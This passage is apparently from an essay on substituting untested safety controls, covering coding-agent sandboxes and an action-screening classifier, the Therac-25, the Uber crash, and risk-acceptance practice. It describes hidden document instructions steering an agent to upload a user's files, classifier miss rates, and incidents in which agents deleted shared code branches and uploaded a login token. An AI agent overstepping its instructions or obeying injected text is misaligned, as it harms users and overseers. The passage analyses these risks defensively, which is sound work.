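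The first is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Like a cap, it limits the harm a bad command can do without judging whether the command is sensible. In 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or how many users would have caught if they had seen the missing prompts.

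The protection also depends on what is inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands (text commands to the operating system), while the agent's file tools and connections to outside services still run directly on the user's computer. A user can close that gap by running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine. Even then, an agent with network access can leak any data it can read and damage any project files it can change.

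Some of these weaknesses have caused failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system and along network routes that it had deliberately left open. An open route is dangerous because the sandbox checks a connection's destination but not its purpose. For example, if a sandbox lets an agent connect to a file-storage service, hidden instructions in a document could lead the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service without breaking the sandbox's rules.

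The second substitute, called auto mode, is closer to an automatic approver. A separate language model, the classifier, checks each risky action and blocks any that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

Before auto mode launched in March 2026, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, according to Anthropic's account of how it built the feature. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company also described incidents from its own use of agents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login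 token to an internal computing cluster.

The classifier's 83% catch rate is far above the testers' 13.6%, but the two tests used different actions, and Anthropic ran both. Because the classifier's sample was only 52 actions, its true miss rate on such actions could be as high as about 28%, by the method used earlier for fake orders. The comparison still favours the classifier over people who click through prompts, but it doesn't show that the classifier would do better than someone who reads each command carefully.

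Programmers can often restore deleted code from a saved version, and they can cancel a leaked login token, though someone may use it first. The user suffers most of the harm from an error, while Anthropic decides how the classifier works. Anthropic therefore has less incentive to be careful than a bank that must refund its customers.

### Software in place of hardware in the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result. Leveson and Turner's 1993 investigation is the standard account of the accidents.

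The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. The beam struck a metal target and passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

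On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, whatever the computer did. AECL left out some of these safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

The company's evidence for this decision was poor. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no apparent justification. Some of the software came from earlier machines that had treated patients without such accidents, which probably made it seem reliable.

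That record was misleading. In 1986, after overdoses at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, a physicist and an operator there discovered that the fault appeared when someone corrected the treatment settings quickly. One patient who should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. Users of the older Therac-20 then found the same error in its software. On that machine it had only blown fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam.

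Such a record can hide many software errors. In a hypothetical case, software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments and a hardware interlock stops every one, so the hospital sees no overdoses in 50,000 treatments. If the manufacturer then removes the interlock and leaves the software unchanged, the hospital should expect five overdoses over the next 50,000. Likewise, a clean year at the purchasing company wouldn't show that its payment system worked well alone if managers had been catching the system's errors.

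AECL also claimed success for a repair it couldn't test. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, changed the design, and said the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed, and AECL eventually added independent hardware that could shut off the beam, which restored the kind of protection it had removed.

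### A human operator in place of automatic braking

Uber did the opposite, replacing an automatic control with a person. On 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled these features whenever its self-driving system was in control, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and partly to keep the two systems from trying to control the car at once. Uber's system did not fully replace the Volvo's emergency braking, and the company relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene.

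Uber had little evidence that operators would do this reliably. It had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the operator's face, so the company could have measured how attentive its operators were, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to avoid hard braking for false alarms, so the car warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was less than four metres from the woman. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking at a phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked only after it.

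Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. According to the NTSB, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but its simulations are the best available estimate of the protection Uber gave up by switching the system off.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and doing nothing effective about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Afterwards Uber kept Volvo's braking active during tests, removed the one-second delay and went back to two operators.

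Uber had a real technical reason for disabling automatic emergency braking, but it treated the operator as an equivalent safeguard without measuring how well operators performed. The purchasing company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose its payment system blocks duplicate orders but also keeps stopping the agent's legitimate repeat purchases. If the company switches the block off because it expects managers to notice duplicates, it replaces a working control with an untested one.

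### Comparing the cases

| | Measurement before the change | Coverage of the original hazard | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who bears the cost of errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European payments | Fraud rates for larger remote payments, fixed limits for small ones | Limits theft but doesn't identify the payer | Usually, with a refund | Largely the bank, when it chose to skip authentication |
| Coding agents | The developer's own tests | The sandbox limits damage, and the classifier finds most bad actions | Often for code, not for leaked data | Mostly the user |
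| Therac-25 | An analysis that left out software errors | Full on paper, but software faults could defeat it | No | The patients |
| Uber | Almost none | Only while the operator was watching | No | The pedestrian |

Banks have to keep measuring fraud after the change and must give up the exemption for larger remote payments if it stays too high. AECL and Uber had no comparable rule. AECL kept the Therac-25 in use through a series of overdoses, and Uber's cars could drive for months with inattentive operators before anything revealed the problem. A bank sees enough fraud in 90 days to calculate a rate. The purchasing company has enough small errors to calculate a rate, but too few large ones.

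In the payment case, the organisation that chose the weaker check also paid for many of the check's mistakes. In the Uber case, the harm fell on other people. The company settled with members of the victim's family and faced no criminal charges, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In both accidents, the organisation removed a safeguard that worked independently of the main system and relied on a substitute whose failure rate it didn't know. Independent hardware would have stopped the overdoses, and a second, attentive operator might have stopped the car. The accidents don't show that software is worse than hardware or that people are worse than automatic brakes.

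Four selected cases also can't show how often replacements succeed. The Therac-25 and the Uber crash are well documented because people died and investigators wrote reports. Many machines now use software for safety functions that hardware once performed, and nobody investigates the ones that work. The cases can't show which difference mattered most, either. The payment scheme had better measurement than the two fatal cases, but its losses could also be refunded and banks had to pay for errors. Any of these might explain why it went better. Separating these explanations would take many more cases, including some in which an organisation measured its substitute carefully and people were still hurt.

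## Who may accept the remaining risk, and for how long?

Some bad orders will get past the purchasing company's cap however well its engineers build it, so somebody has to decide whether the company can tolerate the resulting losses. The company should choose that person before the agent starts, because nobody will want to take responsibility for the decision after a loss.

### The authorizing official

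NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) assigns the decision to accept remaining risk in US federal agencies to a named senior official, the authorizing official, who formally takes responsibility for operating a computer system. A representative may handle the day-to-day work, but the official must make the decision and sign it personally. Several officials can also authorize a system jointly, but the authorization lasts only while they all agree.

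The official reads the assessment of the system's controls and the plan for fixing their faults, then authorizes the system or refuses. An authorization sets conditions on the system's use, normally has an end date, and may list events that trigger a new review.

Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the operations that depend on the system. They understand what the agency would lose if they refused to accept the risk, but they also have an incentive to accept it. Under the framework, they must first consult whoever is responsible for risk across the whole agency, which offsets that incentive a little.

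The head of purchasing has the same conflict of interest in a stronger form. The finance director would be a better choice because they answer for the company's money and have no launch date to meet. The director also needs enough authority, since a manager who may commit only $10,000 can't accept a possible loss of $50,000 on the company's behalf.

### What to write down

The finance director needs a document to read before signing. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes a six-field worksheet that organisations handling card data must complete for each requirement they meet with compensating controls. The last column of the table below gives invented examples of poor answers.

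| Field | What the organisation explains | A poor answer for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The technical or business reason it can't meet the original requirement | "Not enough time" |
| Definition | What the substitutes are, and how they address the original objective and any increased risk | "A spending cap" |
| Objective | What the original control was for, and what the substitute achieves | "Safe purchasing", for both |
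| Identified risk | Any additional risk from lacking the original control | "None, because the cap limits losses" |
| Validation | How it tested the substitutes | "The vendor says the cap works" |
| Maintenance | How it will keep the substitutes working | "Review as needed" |

The poor answer about the objective is the most harmful because it hides what the company is giving up. Honest answers would show the finance director that the approval step was meant to stop bad purchases, while the cap only limits how much they cost.

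The worksheet has no field for the person who accepts the risk, the size of the remaining loss, or the date permission ends. These fields are less necessary under card-data rules because an assessor re-examines every substitute control each year. The purchasing company has no such assessor, so its own record should include all three.

### A record for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company adopts the limits from the earlier design and starts the agent on 1 March 2027. Its record might read as follows.

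| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Untested control | Managers' approval of each order. Nobody has measured their catch rate, so this record counts it as zero. |
| Why not test first? | A full test takes eight weeks. The company could finish it before launch but has chosen to run it alongside the agent. |
| Substitutes | No order above $500, no more than $1,200 a day, and approved suppliers only. An accountant checks each day's orders the next morning. |
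| Harms covered | Large single losses, runaway spending and payments to suppliers that are not on the list |
| Harms not covered | Duplicates, wrong parts and inflated prices on orders up to $500. Injury caused by a wrong part. |
| Evidence that the cap works | An engineer sent 40 orders that broke a limit through the live payment system, some of them at the same moment. The system refused them all. |
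| Residual risk | An expected loss of $200 a month. At most $2,400 if the accountant stops a faulty agent on its second day, and $48,000 if nobody notices before permission ends. |
| Owner | The finance director, by name |
| Expiry | 23 April 2027, when the payment system sets the agent's allowance to zero |
| Events that end permission early | A new model or tool, a second agent, a change to the payment system, more than 300 orders in a month, a payment above any limit, or a new finance director |

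The answer about testing is uncomfortable, but it gives the finance director the true reason the managers weren't tested first, so the director can ask whether starting on 1 March is worth the risk. If the company wrote that it *couldn't* test them first, the director would accept the risk on a false basis.

The length of the test determines the expiry date. Checking four kinds of bad order to the standard described earlier takes 236 fake orders, or about six a day for 40 working days. The company would mix them with 24 genuine past orders a day so that managers can't pass by refusing everything. At three minutes an order, reviewing would take an hour and a half a day.

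The end date also limits the loss. If the accountant misses the problem too, a faulty agent can waste $1,200 on each of 40 working days, which gives the $48,000. Without an end date, the agent could waste $300,000 over a year of 250 working days. The date limits the loss only if the payment system enforces it, since a calendar reminder would not stop an order.

### How airlines fly with broken equipment

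Airlines routinely accept this kind of risk under rules that set the deadline in advance. Normally, all equipment installed on an airliner must work before takeoff. A minimum equipment list names the exceptions, and FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how US operators use one. For example, an aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions may not need its de-icing equipment. The list never includes engines, wings or landing gear, and anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work.

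Each item has a repair category:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry for that item specifies |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The repair period for categories B, C and D starts the day after someone records the fault. If a mechanic records a category B fault on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it, and may not fly the aircraft after that until it does. Some entries also require a procedure before flight, such as having a mechanic secure the broken part.

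An airline may extend a category B or C deadline once without FAA approval. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the extension can't be longer than the original interval. The FAA must approve any further extension, and it can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it.

The US nuclear rule on late tests allows a delay because the equipment probably works. A minimum equipment list treats the item as not working and permits the flight only if the aircraft is safe enough without it. The list is the better model for the purchasing company, which has no grounds to expect its managers to pass.

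Airlines and the FAA also agree on the conditions for flying with faulty equipment before anything breaks, so a captain doesn't have to decide at the gate how much risk is tolerable. To add an item to the list, an airline has to describe how its loss would affect the crew's workload and what the next most critical failure would be. The purchasing company could do the same for its agent now, while nobody is waiting for an answer. The next most critical failure would probably be in the accountant's morning check, which nobody has tested either.

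Several faults that are tolerable alone can be dangerous together. The FAA warns operators about this and expects supervisors to review how many repairs each aircraft has outstanding. In a company, different people may accept the exceptions. Suppose the IT manager accepts a month's delay in removing a banned supplier from the approved list, while the finance director lets an agent keep running when its approval step isn't working. Each decision looks harmless, but together they let the agent buy from the banned supplier without anyone reviewing the order first. One person should therefore keep a list of every open exception that affects the agent.

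### Why an exception needs an end date

Before launch, the head of purchasing has to deal with the missing test, because the agent can't start without either the test or a substitute. Once the cap lets the agent start, the test becomes a cost with no obvious return. It would take 60 hours of managers' time, or $3,600 at $60 an hour, and a bad result would force the company to redesign its approval step. In any given week, postponing the test costs less than running it.

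An end date restores the pressure to run the test, because the agent has to stop if there is no result by then. Blocking orders above $500 until managers pass the test also helps, since purchasing staff have to place those orders by hand in the meantime. The company must be able to manage without the agent when the permission ends. If nobody still knows how to order stationery without it by April, the finance director will renew the permission whatever the evidence, so at least one employee should keep placing ordinary orders by hand.

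Exceptions can accumulate, as they did in NASA's space shuttle program. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. That summer the newspaper Florida Today reported that the shuttle had been flying with 1,672 waivers, or formal exceptions, for accepted flaws in systems whose failure could destroy it. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that this was twice the number in force when *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

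Many of the waivers were obsolete, so the total overstates the number of current dangers. It also doesn't show that any waiver caused the accident. But a manager looking for the serious exceptions had to find them among hundreds that no longer mattered. When NASA later removed the obsolete waivers, the programme's deputy manager said that the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on real problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to provide it.

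### Renewal and drift

An early change can make the record wrong before its end date. Different changes undermine different entries:

| Change | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|
| A new model behind the agent | The estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, and the managers' test if the new model's mistakes or explanations look different |
| A new tool, such as email | The list of harms not covered, because the agent can now disclose prices or make promises without paying |
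| Twice as many orders | The daily limit, which would block ordinary purchases, and the accountant's workload |
| An update to the payment system | The test of the cap |

The $1,200 limit still works if the model changes, because the payment system adds up orders in the same way whichever model sends them. But the expected loss of $200 a month no longer applies, because it was based on the old model's errors. If the vendor updates the model automatically, the company may not know, so the contract should require notice.

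*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected. This gives a company that relies on an AI reviewer to watch its agent another reason to grant permissions only for short periods.

Gradual change is harder to catch than a new model. Suppose purchasing staff ask to raise the daily limit by 10% every month, and the finance director approves each request after comparing it only with the previous month's limit. After a year the limit has risen from $1,200 to about $3,800, although nobody approved a large increase. At each renewal, the director should compare the proposed terms with the original record.

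The aviation rule on extensions would suit the company. The finance director could renew the permission once, for up to eight more weeks, and any further renewal would need approval from someone more senior. Renewing on the same terms doubles the worst case to $96,000, so the director should sign for that total, not just the additional $48,000. NIST has a similar safeguard for when the authorizing official changes. A new official who finds the current risk unacceptable may set new conditions for continuing, but may not use them to extend the original end date.

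NIST lets agencies drop the end date once they have completed a full review of a system, provided they monitor it well enough for the official to keep judging its risk. The purchasing company could do the same if its managers pass their test and it keeps sending them a few fake orders every week. Until then, its monitoring would cover the cap but not the approval step.

### Accepting a risk for other people

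One entry in the record does not belong with the others, because the people at risk have no say in the finance director's decision. A duplicate order loses the company money, but if the agent orders the wrong brake pads for a delivery van, the driver or a pedestrian may be hurt. NIST tells authorizing officials to consider the risk to individuals and other organisations as well as to their own agency, but the officials still don't bear other people's risk themselves.

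Independent review is one remedy. After the *Columbia* accident, the investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA policy now calls for independent evaluation of crew safety throughout a programme, based on explicit assumptions and objective evidence. A reviewer with no launch date to meet is more likely to reject a weak argument. But the purchasing company would be paying the reviewer, and the reviewer wouldn't be exposed to the risk of riding in the van either.

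The company could also ask the people at risk. An earlier NASA policy required formal consent from anyone whose own safety would be at risk. It also required consent from someone in their supervisory chain, because an employee may be reluctant to refuse. The US military's system-safety standard, quoted by AcqNotes, requires a representative of the users to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If experience later shows that the risk differs from the estimate, somebody has to accept the revised risk too. The purchasing company could consult its drivers, but it cannot ask every pedestrian on their routes.

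Insurance can pay an injured pedestrian, up to the policy's limit. An insurer may also refuse to cover an agent whose approval step nobody has tested, which would give the company an outside check. But insurance weakens the company's reason to be careful. If the company pays the first $2,000 of a $60,000 claim, it bears only a thirtieth of the cost.

Legal liability has the opposite effect because it returns the cost to the company that took the risk, as it does to European banks that skip authentication. Companies have less reason to be careful when victims can't trace the harm to its source. If only one injured person in four could prove that the agent's order was to blame, an injury worth $100,000 in compensation would cost the company $25,000 on average. The finance director should therefore see the full $100,000 in the record, not the share the company expects to pay.

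None of these remedies gives the pedestrian a choice, which is a reason to limit the risks a company may accept on behalf of outsiders. A workable rule is that the agent must not expose outsiders to more danger than the company's human buyers did. The strictest limit, a ban on putting anyone at risk who doesn't benefit in return, would go too far, since anyone who runs a delivery van puts pedestrians at some risk.

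The company can't yet show that it meets this rule for brake pads. It can treat brake pads and other safety parts as airlines treat engines, and take them off the agent's list until it has tested its managers on orders for such parts. A human buyer can order them in the meantime. The finance director then signs only for losses that fall on the company itself, such as duplicate filters and overpriced bearings.
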